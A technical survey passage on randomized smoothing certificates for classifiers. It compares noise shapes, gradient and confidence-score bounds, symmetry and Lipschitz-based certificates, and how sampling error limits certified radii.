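A truncated probe overlaps with standard Gaussian smoothing noise, but it helps only if f errs less often on the shorter vectors than a half-space would. On ImageNet, 90% of standard Gaussian noise vectors have lengths within 0.3% of the typical length. A half-space has almost the same error rate throughout this range. If a network's error rate varies just as little with length, its q_A doesn't rule out the half-space.

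### Other noise shapes

In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) looked for noise that works better with double sampling. They replaced the square in the exponent of the standard and generalised Gaussian densities with another power, η.

For the standard Gaussian, the exponent η hardly matters. Shu and colleagues derived an approximate radius formula for high dimensions that doesn't contain η and approaches the usual Gaussian formula as d grows. Almost all the noise lies in a thin shell for any η, and noise spread evenly over a thin shell gives the same certificate. In their experiments, increasing η from 1 to 8 usually changed certified accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point at most.

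For the generalised Gaussian, theory and experiment disagreed about which powers η work best. Under the concentration assumption, Shu and colleagues proved that powers below 2 also give a radius of at least 0.02σ√d, and they calculated larger constants for smaller η in most cases. On trained networks, larger η worked better, which they attribute to real classifiers not fully satisfying the assumption. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet with double sampling.

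| Smoothing noise | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised, η = 0.5 | 26.3% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Generalised, η = 2 (the original method) | 35.2% | 18.8% | 6.1% |
| Generalised, η = 8 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 10.1% |
| Standard Gaussian | 38.0% | 21.5% | 11.4% |

The largest improvement over the original method was 6.4 percentage points, from 2.2% to 8.6% at radius 3.25, where standard Gaussian noise reached 10.1%. Although the networks had been trained with generalised noise, η = 8 did not beat the standard Gaussian at any of the 14 radii tested on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

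As the power η increased, certified accuracy rose, but the advantage of double sampling over the Neyman-Pearson certificate shrank. A larger η makes the lengths of the noise vectors more uniform, bringing the noise closer to the thin shell of the standard Gaussian. This gives the smoothed classifier larger certificates to begin with, but leaves less variation in length for a length-based probe to measure. Shu and colleagues expect the standard Gaussian's results to be an upper limit for this family of noises.

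*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) has a similar name but addresses a different problem. It uses one smoothed model to choose the noise level for another, and certifies each in the usual way.

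## Measuring gradients and confidence scores

A second noise distribution requires extra runs of f, but we can get more information from the noisy copies already used to estimate p_A. We know each copy's position as well as its predicted class, which tells us how steeply A's share of the votes changes around x. If the network outputs a confidence score for each class, we also know how close each decision was.

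### Estimating the gradient from votes

The earlier formula for the slope of the smoothed score ĥ extends to the whole gradient and to any σ:

∇ĥ(x) = E[ε h(x + ε)] / σ².

To estimate the gradient, we average the noise vectors of the copies that f classifies as A, counting the others as zero, and divide by σ². The average points away from the side of x where most of f's errors lie, and is zero if the errors balance.

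Averaging the network's backpropagated gradients over noisy copies of the input would be unreliable. Votes have no useful gradient, and almost all the change in a network's scores may occur in a thin, steep region that the sampled copies miss. In an example from *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, the slope at a noisy copy is 2N with probability 1/(2N) and zero otherwise. The average slope is 1, but in about 61% of samples of N copies, every slope is zero.

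The formula with votes avoids this problem, but each coordinate of the estimate has its own sampling error, and these errors add up. With 100,000 copies, the error vector typically has a length of 8.8 percentage points per σ on CIFAR-10 and 61 on ImageNet, even after subtracting 1/2 from h to reduce the error. By comparison, the steepest possible slope at p_A = 0.9 is 17.5 percentage points per σ. According to *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, a reliable estimate of the whole vector requires 10 billion copies for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet.

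For an ℓ2 certificate, the length of the gradient is enough. To estimate it, we can split the copies into two halves, compute the average for each, and take the dot product of the two averages. Their errors are independent, so they cancel on average, whereas the error in a single squared average would tend to make the gradient look longer than it is. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* multiplies noise vectors in separate pairs, and the number of copies it needs grows in proportion to d. The dot product of two averages uses every pairing between the halves, so the number of copies needed grows only as √d.

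### The worst classifier with a given gradient

The gradient adds a constraint to the minimisation problem. By the generalised Neyman-Pearson lemma, the worst classifier now returns A where the likelihood ratio is at most a linear function of z, instead of a constant. The ratio grows exponentially in the direction of δ, so this region is convex.

The most damaging perturbation goes straight against the gradient. For that direction, the worst classifier returns A in a slab between two flat faces perpendicular to the gradient. Measure positions along the attack direction in units of σ, and let the faces be at w₂ and w₁, with w₂ < w₁. Writing φ for the standard Gaussian density, the conditions are

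Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p_A,

φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ‖∇ĥ(x)‖,

Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = 1/2.

The first two equations fix the slab, and the third gives the certified radius σr, which is tight for a known p_A and gradient length. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* and *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* derived this certificate independently in 2020. *Higher-Order Certification* prints the second equation with the opposite sign in its corollary. It calls the certificate first-order because it uses first derivatives, while *Tight Second-Order Certificates* calls it second-order because it limits how fast the slope can change.

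If the slope is as steep as p_A allows, the slab's rear face is infinitely far away, so the slab is the usual half-space. If the slope is gentler, some of the errors must lie on the far side of x. The table gives radii in units of σ.

| Slope at x | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| steepest possible | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| half the steepest | 0.39 | 1.43 | 2.43 |
| zero | 0.68 | 1.64 | 2.58 |

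The first row is also the standard radius. Even with a perfect measurement, the gradient can add at most 28% to this radius at p_A = 0.9 and 11% at p_A = 0.99. The relative gain is large only when the standard radius is small.

*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* explains the limit by noting that two error regions, one in front of x and one behind it, are enough to make the gradient zero, even without errors on every other side. Each region can hold half the errors, so the certified radius is always below σΦ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2), the standard radius for a classifier with half the error rate. The four shapes from the earlier calculations, all with p_A = 0.9, show how much robustness the certificate still misses.

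| Shape | Standard radius | Radius with exact gradient | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 1.28σ | 1.28σ | 1.28σ |
| Slab | 1.28σ | 1.64σ | 1.64σ |
| Interval | 1.28σ | 1.36σ | infinite |
| Ball, d = 3,072 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ | 10.1σ |

The slab is the worst case among classifiers with its p_A and gradient, so its certificate is exact in any dimension. The ball has the same p_A and also has zero gradient, so it gets the same certified radius, even though its errors lie in every direction from x.

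### A certified region that is not a ball

A certificate based on p_A alone has the same radius in every direction, but adding the gradient makes the radius depend on direction. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* proves that the region certified from both is convex and symmetric around the line through x along the gradient. The region extends farthest in the direction of the gradient and least in the opposite direction. At right angles to the gradient, A's share has zero slope, so for p_A = 0.9 the region extends at least 1.64σ, however steep the gradient is.

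An ℓ2 ball always includes the worst direction, so its radius can grow only if the slope in that direction is gentler than a half-space's. Other perturbation sets may exclude the worst direction or extend less far in it. An ℓ1 ball has 2d corners, each changing a single coordinate. Because the certified region is convex, certifying the corners certifies everything between them, and the most dangerous corner changes the coordinate with the largest gradient component. If a CIFAR-10 classifier's gradient is spread evenly over its 3,072 coordinates, each coordinate has only 1/55 of the total slope, and the ℓ1 radius is at least 1.63σ even if the ℓ2 radius is still 1.28σ.

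Measuring the gradient has the largest possible effect for linear classifiers. Their gradient is as steep as p_A allows, which leaves only one classifier in the consistent set, so the certified region is the entire half-space. The next table assumes p_A = 0.9, equal weights on all 3,072 coordinates and an exact gradient.

| Perturbations | Slope that matters | Radius from p_A alone | Radius with gradient |
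|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ‖∇ĥ‖₂ | 1.28σ | 1.28σ |
| ℓ2, red channel only | length of the gradient's red part | 1.28σ | 2.22σ |
| ℓ1 | ‖∇ĥ‖∞, the largest component | 1.28σ | 71σ |
| ℓ∞ | ‖∇ĥ‖₁/√d | 0.023σ | 0.023σ |

An attacker who can alter only the red channel can use only a third of the weights, so the true radius is √3 times as large. The measurement does not increase the ℓ∞ radius, because the radius from p_A alone is already exact for equal weights. If all the weight were on one coordinate, the measurement would instead greatly increase the ℓ∞ radius and leave the ℓ1 radius unchanged.

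The number of copies needed to measure these slopes also varies. The error in the largest component grows only as the square root of log d, but the ℓ∞ certificate uses the sum of the absolute values of the components, and the number of copies needed to estimate that sum still grows in proportion to d.

### What gradients gained on trained networks

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* tested the certificate on the networks of Cohen and colleagues, using 200,000 noisy copies per image for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet. In the 2020 results, reported as curves, certified accuracy rose only marginally in ℓ2 but substantially in ℓ1 and for ℓ2 changes to the red channel. In ℓ∞, 4 million copies gave a small gain on CIFAR-10. Smoothing with uniform noise still gave better ℓ1 certificates but does poorly in ℓ2, so the paper recommends its method for defending against several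 kinds of perturbation with one smoothed classifier.

The paper attributes the marginal ℓ2 gains to standard radii that are already near-optimal, which is true only in the first sense of "tight". In the ball example, the gradient can add little even when the true radius is eight times the standard one, so the small gains don't show that the standard radii are close to the networks' true radii.

Sampling error reduces the gains further. A steeper slope means a smaller radius, so a valid certificate has to use an upper confidence bound on the slope. With the sample sizes in these experiments, that bound is about 4 percentage points per σ even if the true slope is zero. The measurement therefore stops helping once p_A passes about 98.5%, a standard radius of about 2.2σ. At p_A = 0.99, for example, no classifier can have a slope above 2.7 percentage points per σ, so a bound of 4 adds no information.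 This fits the paper's finding that most of the improvement came at smaller radii. When the paper recalculated its ImageNet ℓ1 certificates as if it had drawn up to 6.4 million copies, the gains extended to larger radii, but not to the largest.

The estimator in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* needs even more copies. On MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, the certificates did not improve significantly until the estimator used 10 million copies per image. With fewer copies, the certificates can shrink, because estimating two quantities leaves a smaller allowance for error in p_A.

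*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* also describes the ℓ2 gains from gradients as small, especially on ImageNet. It compares the published gradient curves with its own second-noise results, which show visible gains with 100,000 copies. The comparison used different networks, and the second-noise method was helped by a smoothing distribution that suits it.

### Pairs of opposite noise vectors

A cheaper way to find out whether errors lie on both sides of x is to run f on x + ε and x − ε for each noise vector ε. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* calls this dipole smoothing. It measures C_S, the probability that both copies get class A, and C_N, the probability that the first does and the second doesn't. Together they add up to p_A. For a perturbation of s standard deviations, A's share is at least

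Φ(Φ⁻¹(C_N) − s) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + C_S)/2) − s) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − C_S)/2) − s).

When two opposite copies are both misclassified, a step towards one is a step away from the other, so the attacker can't benefit from both. With p_A = 0.9, the radius is 1.64σ if all errors come in opposite pairs and 1.28σ if none do. If errors on opposite copies are independent, both copies are misclassified in 1% of pairs and the radius is 1.31σ.

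The sampling error of C_S and C_N doesn't depend on d. With a million runs of f per image, the method gave modest improvements on 100 test images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mostly where the standard radius was small. Where the standard radius was already large, the extra estimation error typically reduced the certified radius by less than 1%.

### All derivatives at one point

The Taylor series of a Gaussian-smoothed score at any one point determines the score everywhere. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* proves this by bounding the terms of the series. At a distance R, the ratio between successive bounds is at most 2R/(σ√(k + 1)) at order k. For any R, this ratio tends to zero as k grows, so the series converges.

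If we knew every derivative at x, the consistent set would contain only f, apart from differences of probability zero. For two classes, the certificate would then equal the true radius for every kind of perturbation. The paper concludes that the impossibility theorems for high dimension can't apply to certificates that use higher derivatives, and that large ℓp radii are possible for all p. The first conclusion is correct, but the second holds only for smoothed classifiers whose true radii are large, which excludes the ball in ℓ∞ as d grows.

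The theorem doesn't lead to a practical method. The ratio in the proof falls below 1 only when k exceeds about 4R²/σ², which is 36 for a distance of 3σ. A CIFAR-10 classifier already has 4.7 million distinct second derivatives and 4.8 billion distinct third derivatives. Each would need its own estimate and add a constraint to the worst-case problem. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* calls the full problem intractable, since an exact certificate would need infinitely many orders.

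### From confidence scores to a bound

Many networks give each class a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* averages these scores over the noise instead of counting votes. Its smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest average. If class A's average is above one half, that class must be A. The aim is to guarantee a level of confidence as well as a class, since a vote with a score of 0.51 would otherwise count the same as one with 0.99.

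If we record only A's average score, the standard formula applies with the average in place of p_A. Knowing the distribution of scores can give a larger radius. For example, if A's score is 0.55 on every noisy copy, the formula certifies a radius of only 0.13σ, but no perturbation can lower the average score, because the score is 0.55 everywhere the noise can reach.

To use the distribution of scores, let h(z) now stand for A's score at z, and choose two thresholds s₁ < s₂. Replace each score by the highest threshold it reaches, or by 0 if it reaches neither. This can only lower the average, so at the perturbed input

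E[h(Y)] ≥ s₁P(h(Y) ≥ s₁) + (s₂ − s₁)P(h(Y) ≥ s₂).

Each probability on the right concerns a yes-or-no event, just like a vote. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two events at x. Applying the Neyman-Pearson lemma to each one gives

E[h(Y)] ≥ s₁Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ) + (s₂ − s₁)Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Each additional threshold adds another term of the same form. Treating the terms separately does not loosen the bound, because the worst cases are all half-spaces facing the same way, so a single network whose score decreases in steps along δ attains all of them at once.

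Suppose the score is 0.9 on 80% of noisy copies, 0.4 on 19% and 0 on the remaining 1%. The average is 0.796, which by itself certifies a radius of 0.83σ. With thresholds at 0.4 and 0.9, p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.8, so the bound is

0.4 Φ(2.33 − s) + 0.5 Φ(0.84 − s), where s = ‖δ‖/σ.

In the worst case, the score is 0.9 up to 0.84σ from x, 0.4 from there to 2.33σ, and 0 beyond. If only the average were known, the score could fall from 1 to 0 in a single step. With the extra information, the lower bound on the average score stays above one half up to s = 1.30, which makes the radius 57% larger than the one certified from the average alone.

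### Gains over the average, and a comparison with votes

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* tested the bound in 2020 on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks of Cohen and colleagues, with 100,000 noisy copies per image. It spaced the thresholds so that equal numbers of scores fell between them. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was significantly higher than with the average-only bound on both datasets, for example at a radius of 0.25. The paper also certified the margin, which is A's score minus the highest score of any other class. When the only requirement was that A stay ahead, the margin gave slightly better results than the average score. In most cases, the average-only bound would have given worse results even with the best possible estimate of the average, so the gain came from the extra information.

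The method needs a confidence bound that holds for every threshold at once, so it uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which allows the same error at all of them. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, this error is 0.6 percentage points. In the example where every score is 0.55, it reduces the radius from infinity to 1.17σ. Ordinary votes from the same network would all go to A and certify 3.8σ, because the usual confidence bound is much narrower when a vote is unanimous.

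*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* raises a related objection. It argues that if the only goal is to certify the class, setting the winning score on each copy to 1 and using the standard formula only increases the radius. Suppose there are two classes and A's score is 0.6 on 95% of copies and 0 on the rest. With exact probabilities, the score distribution certifies 0.68σ, while votes certify 1.64σ. But the objection doesn't hold for every network. In the example with two thresholds, votes certify only 0.84σ, compared with 1.30σ from the scores, because a vote count ignores the 0.4 that A still receives on most of the copies it loses. Averaging does better when A's wins are confident and its losses are narrow. The experiments in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* don't show which case is more common in trained networks, because they compare the score distribution with the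 average score, not with votes.

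## Using known structure: decision trees, symmetries and Lipschitz bounds

Probe noises, gradients and confidence scores all require us to run f. If we know something about how f works, we can remove classifiers from the consistent set without running f again. We might know one of its processing steps, a symmetry, a limit on how steeply its scores can change, or the whole model.

### Rounded inputs

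Suppose every pixel is black or white, with value 0 or 1. We add Gaussian noise, and f begins by rounding each noisy pixel back to 0 or 1. The worst classifier for Gaussian noise is a half-space, which depends on the exact noisy values, but f's output depends only on the rounded ones. The noise therefore affects f only by flipping pixels, each with probability 0.2 when σ = 0.594.

We can therefore replace the Gaussian formula with the exact bound for random flips. Certifying a prediction against one changed pixel requires a p_A above 0.954 with the Gaussian formula, but only above 0.875 with the exact bound. For two changed pixels, the thresholds are 0.991 and 0.969.

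Lee and colleagues compared the two bounds in 2019 on the same smoothed network for black-and-white MNIST digits. They also tried every possible change of one or two pixels to count how many predictions were actually safe.

| Certified accuracy from | One changed pixel | Two changed pixels |
|---|---|---|
| p_A and the Gaussian formula | 83.0% | 55.7% |
| p_A and the rounding step | 92.1% | 77.4% |
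| exhaustive search | 95.4% | 92.6% |

For two pixels, knowing about the rounding recovers more than half of the shortfall. The rest is information loss, and recovering it would require further facts about the network. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 possible changes of one or two pixels, and allowing a third would add 80 million, so exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

### Decision trees

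A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to it. For some trees, we can find the worst attack exactly without trying every attack. Lee and colleagues consider trees whose inputs are bits, where each node tests one bit and no two nodes test the same bit. The noise keeps each bit with probability α and flips it otherwise.

Let V(i) be the probability that a noisy input that has reached node i ends at a leaf labelled A. The node sends inputs to the right if its bit is 1 and to the left if it is 0. Let a be the probability of going right, which is α if the original bit is 1 and 1 − α if it is 0. Then

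V(i) = a V(right) + (1 − a) V(left).

Working upwards from the leaves gives p_A at the root, with no sampling. If an attacker changes the bit at node i, a and 1 − a trade places. Let W(i, r) be the lowest probability of A that an attacker can achieve from node i by changing at most r bits. It is the smaller of two quantities:

- if the attacker leaves the node's own bit alone, the minimum of a W(right, s) + (1 − a) W(left, r − s) over s from 0 to r;
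- if the attacker changes it, the minimum of (1 − a) W(right, s) + a W(left, r − 1 − s) over s from 0 to r − 1.

In both cases, s is the number of changes the attacker makes in the right-hand subtree. The two subtrees don't share any bits, so the attacker can plan the changes to each one separately. This is why each bit may appear only once.

In one example, a tree reads two bits of a longer input and returns B if both are 0 and A otherwise. The input has a 1 in the first bit and a 0 in the second, and the noise flips each bit with probability 0.3. At the second node, A has probability 0.3, and changing the second bit would raise this to 0.7. At the root, p_A is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79. If the attacker changes the first bit, p_A falls to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and no further change can lower it.

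| Bits changed | Lowest share of A for this tree | Worst case from p_A alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Class A keeps its majority no matter how many bits the attacker changes, but a certificate based on p_A alone covers only one change. As with the band classifier, the attacker can move the input into the middle of the wrong region, but most noisy copies still land outside it.

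The algorithm uses the actual tree, so the consistent set contains only f, and the certificate has no information loss, relaxation loss or sampling loss. Lee and colleagues used it on Bace, a dataset of molecules described by 1,024 bits, each recording whether a chemical substructure is present. On average over the training data, the exact lowest probability exceeded the bound from p_A alone by 0.358 for one changed bit and 0.402 for two. These gaps directly measure the underestimation on a trained model, and they are large for quantities that can't exceed 1. But they may not apply to neural networks, which can use all their input bits, while a small tree uses only a few.

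### Symmetries

Some models give the same answer when the whole input is shifted or rotated. Schuchardt and Günnemann study classifiers for point clouds, which are lists of N points in two or three dimensions, such as the output of a laser scanner. They prove that if the base classifier f is invariant to translation, rotation, reflection or reordering of the points, then so is the Gaussian-smoothed classifier g.

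The simplest certificate starts with the standard ball of radius R and adds everything that the symmetry can carry into it. The set of inputs that the symmetry can reach from a given input is called its orbit, so this is an orbit-based certificate. For translation, it covers a perturbation δ whenever

‖δ − δ̄‖₂ < R,

where δ̄ moves every point by the average displacement. Take two points on a line, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, so that R = 0.64. If the attacker moves both points by 1,000, δ − δ̄ is zero and the prediction holds. If the attacker moves only one of them, by 0.9, that counts as a shared shift of 0.45 and a remainder of length 0.9/√2 = 0.64, which is just inside the limit. The symmetry therefore helps even against an attack that isn't itself a translation.

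Schuchardt and Günnemann then look for the tight certificate, which is the exact worst case over all invariant classifiers with the measured p_A. For translation, it equals the orbit-based certificate. A translation-invariant classifier depends only on the positions of the points relative to their centre, and the noise in those positions is still Gaussian, so the worst-case decision region is again a half-space.

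For rotation, the tight certificate is strictly stronger than the orbit-based one unless the perturbed cloud is a rotated copy of the original. Consider a single point at the origin of the plane. A classifier that is invariant to rotation about the origin can use only the noisy point's distance from the origin. With p_A = 0.9, the worst such classifier returns A inside a disc, and its true radius is 1.89σ instead of 1.28σ. The orbit-based certificate gains nothing because moving the point off the origin isn't a rotation. The tight certificate's larger radius comes entirely from excluding half-spaces, which are not invariant.

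In general, the worst rotation-invariant classifier compares two averages over all rotations t. It returns A at z if

β(z, x + δ)/β(z, x) ≤ κ, where β(z, x) is the average of exp(⟨tz, x⟩/σ²).

Here ⟨tz, x⟩ is the dot product of the rotated noisy cloud with x, and κ is set so that A's share at x is p_A. The certificate is easier to compute for some symmetries than for others.

| Symmetry | Tight certificate |
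|---|---|
| translation | a formula, equal to the orbit-based certificate |
| rotation in two dimensions | random samples of four numbers, without running f |
| rotation in three dimensions | random samples and numerical integration over rotations |
| rotation and translation | centre the data, then proceed as for rotation |
| reflection, reordering | not derived in the 2022 paper; only the orbit-based certificate |

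In two dimensions, each confidence bound takes about 0.6 seconds with 100,000 samples.

The extra gain for rotation depends on the size of the cloud relative to the noise, which Schuchardt and Günnemann measure by the ℓ2 length of all the coordinates together. For a cloud of length 0.01 with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8, the tight certificate covers a change of scale with a perturbation length of up to 0.73, compared with 0.4 for the orbit-based certificate. The gain shrinks as the cloud grows because an invariant classifier can then imitate a half-space more closely. For example, near a single point 100σ from the origin, a circle around the origin is almost a straight line.

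Real point clouds are large in this sense. The average length was 10.67 for MNIST digits converted to points and 19.17 for ModelNet40, a set of 3D object models, while accuracy stayed above 50% only at much smaller σ. In one experiment, Schuchardt and Günnemann perturbed each cloud by a random vector of length 0.1 and then rotated it by up to 10 degrees, with σ = 0.1. The standard certificate covered almost none of the perturbed clouds once the rotation reached 2 degrees. Such a rotation moves an average MNIST cloud by 0.37, while the largest radius that can be certified from 10,000 noisy copies is about 0.32. Both symmetry-aware certificates covered nearly the same share at every angle, and the tight one certified no cloud that the orbit-based one missed.

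The practical gain was therefore against attacks that were partly rotations. Against the rest of the perturbation, the certified radius for these large clouds was about the same as before.

### A limit on slope

The half-space classifier jumps from A to B at its boundary. A network's confidence scores change continuously, so a bound on their steepness rules out the half-space. Let F(z), between 0 and 1, be the score the network gives class A at z, and suppose F is L-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance. The smoothed classifier must average these scores instead of votes, because votes change abruptly at decision boundaries. Here p_A is the average score at x under the noise.

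For a given p_A, a step makes the average change fastest. Delattre and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that under the Lipschitz condition the worst case is a ramp, which takes a distance of 1/L to rise from 0 to 1. Measure positions from x in the direction in which the score rises, and let the ramp start at s₀. The measured average fixes s₀ through

p_A = 1 − L ∫ Φ(s/σ) ds, taken from s₀ to s₀ + 1/L.

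The steepest possible slope of the average is then

L [Φ((s₀ + 1/L)/σ) − Φ(s₀/σ)].

The bracket is the probability that a noisy copy lands on the ramp, where the score has slope L; everywhere else the score is flat. As before, dividing by the Gaussian density φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)) gives K, the slope of Φ⁻¹ of the average score. The theorem takes the largest K in a ball around x, and the certified radius for two classes is Φ⁻¹(p_A)/K. As L grows, the ramp approaches a step, K approaches 1/σ, and the radius approaches the standard σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

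The ramp problem also has an exact solution. As with the half-space, the same ramp is the worst case however far the attack moves the input, so the prediction holds up to the ramp's midpoint. A ramp of width 1/L is a step function smoothed by uniform noise of that width. The distance to the midpoint is therefore the p_A quantile of the sum of the Gaussian noise and a uniform variable between −1/(2L) and 1/(2L).

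Delattre and colleagues plot their radii for L = 4 and σ = 0.12. For those values, the calculation gives the following.

| p_A | Standard radius | Φ⁻¹(p_A)/K, with K taken at x | Exact radius for the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| 0.99 | 0.279 | 0.311 | 0.322 |

With the formula, the gain falls from 18% at p_A = 0.6 to 11% at p_A = 0.99, but the noise level has a larger effect. The relative gain depends on L and σ only through the product Lσ, which is a measure of the noise relative to the width of the ramp. With L = 4, raising σ from 0.12 to 0.5 reduces the gain to about 1%, because the noise then smooths the step far more than the ramp does. As σ shrinks to zero, the exact radius approaches (p_A − ½)/L, the radius guaranteed by the Lipschitz condition without noise.

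Limiting the base classifier's Lipschitz constant L can also reduce sampling loss. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) connects this constant with the variance of the classifier's outputs under noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a standard inequality shows that the variance is at most L²σ². Any score between 0 and 1 already has a variance of at most 0.25, so the inequality helps only if Lσ is below 0.5. For example, Lσ is 0.48 when L = 4 and σ = 0.12.

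### Estimated and proved constants

The theorem requires an upper bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is usually computed by multiplying the constants of the layers. For most networks the product is far too large, because it covers the worst case, in which each layer stretches most in exactly the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Delattre and colleagues compared these products with local estimates, which they found by searching for the steepest change within 0.15 of an input. LiResNet is designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, and ResNet-110 is an ordinary network.

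| Network | Training noise | Local estimate of L | Product over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | none | 235 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | σ = 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110 | σ = 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| LiResNet | none | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | σ = 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

Training with noise makes both networks less steep around their inputs, but the product for ResNet-110 doesn't reflect this. With L near 10¹⁰, the ramp is so narrow that the new certificate is practically the same as the old one.

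The estimates can't replace the products in a certificate because a search can miss the steepest place, which makes L too small and the radius too large. The search also covered the wrong region. It went no farther than 0.15 from the original image, but at σ = 0.12 a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 6.7 away. Delattre and colleagues plot radii based on estimated constants. These radii help explain the shortfall but, as the paper acknowledges, do not certify anything.

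On CIFAR-10, for a LiResNet trained at σ = 0.5 and smoothed with noise of σ = 0.12, the accuracy curve based on estimated Lipschitz constants was closer to the network's accuracy under attack than the standard certified curve was. This suggests that the lack of a slope limit in the standard certificate accounts for part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack in that network.

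A Lipschitz bound explains much less for ResNet-110. Even if someone proved that L = 19 held everywhere, the exact radius at p_A = 0.9 would grow by only 0.8% at σ = 0.12 and 0.05% at σ = 0.5. A ramp's errors still all lie on one side of x and extend indefinitely, so a slope limit can't recover the extra robustness of classifiers like the slab or the interval.

The product of LiResNet's layer-wise Lipschitz constants, which is 6, could support a real certificate if each constant is a proved upper bound. At σ = 0.12 and p_A = 0.9, the exact radius would be about 8% larger than the standard radius.

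### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models, which are large networks trained to remove noise from images, can be used as classifiers with a provable Lipschitz constant for a different reason. To classify an image, we add noise at many levels, have the model reconstruct the original once for each possible class label, and choose the label with the smallest average error. Because this procedure already averages over Gaussian noise, its output can't change too quickly as the image changes.

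Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, turn this observation into a theorem. They clip the reconstructed pixels to lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the errors within fixed limits. The probability that the classifier gives to any class then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

(1/(2√2)) (√(2/π) + 2/√d) × the average of w_t/σ_t over noise levels t,

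where σ_t is the noise at level t and w_t is the weight of its error in the total. The network's depth and layer constants don't appear, so the bound avoids the huge products of ordinary networks.

The constant is provable, but the certified radii are small. They can't exceed about 0.39 even if one class has all the probability, because the proof assumes the steepest slope along the whole path of the attack. On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 0.0002, a twentieth of one brightness level on a single pixel. Giving every noise level the same weight raised it to 0.009, and dropping all levels with σ_t up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156. Changing the weights also changes the classifier, and Chen and colleagues caution that the true radius may fall as the certified one rises.

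They got their much stronger headline results, such as 70.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, without using this constant. They modified the diffusion classifier to accept noisy images, smoothed it, and applied the standard Gaussian formula. In an appendix, they sketch how a Lipschitz limit on f would improve that formula, using the same kind of ramp, but they found no closed-form solution and did not add the improvement to their certificates.

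### The price of an assumption

A structural certificate holds only if the base classifier f has the assumed property, whereas the standard formula holds for any f. For example, if we assume a Lipschitz constant of L = 4 with σ = 0.12 and measure an average score of 0.9, the Lipschitz certificate gives a radius of 0.177. If the score is actually a sharp step, the smoothed classifier's prediction changes at a distance of 0.154, so the guarantee is false. Sampling more noisy copies would not reveal the mistake, because the average score is 0.9 in both cases.

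Some properties are easier to establish than others. A program can check that no bit appears twice in a decision tree. A designer can build in translation invariance by subtracting the point cloud's centre before passing it to the network. Training on shifted examples isn't enough, because it makes the network only approximately invariant and the translation certificate covers shifts of any length, including ones far outside the training data. A Lipschitz constant requires a proven bound over the whole region that the noise reaches, and a new proof whenever further training changes the weights.

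## Measurements on trained networks: sampling error, attacks and probes

For the slab, the ball and the other constructed classifiers, we could calculate the true radius and exactly how much the certificate underestimated it. Nobody can do that for a large trained network. Researchers can instead measure how the certified radius depends on the number of noisy copies, how small a perturbation an attack needs, and how the votes change when the noise gets wider. These measurements put limits on the losses in certified radius but rarely give the size of any one loss.

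### The ceiling set by the number of noisy copies

Suppose f returns class A on k of n noisy copies. The usual lower bound on p_A, from Clopper and Pearson (1934), is the value of p_A at which f would return A on k or more copies with probability α. With α = 0.001, the bound exceeds the actual p_A in at most 0.1% of runs.

If f returns A on all n copies, the bound solves pⁿ = α, so it equals α^(1/n). With 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. Cohen and colleagues point out that this limit applies even when f returns A everywhere. In that case the true radius and the radius computed from the exact p_A of 1 are both infinite, so the whole shortfall comes from sampling.

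The table gives certified radii at 99.9% confidence, using the short formula.

| Noisy copies | All vote for A | 90% vote for A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.28σ |
| no sampling error | no limit | 1.28σ |

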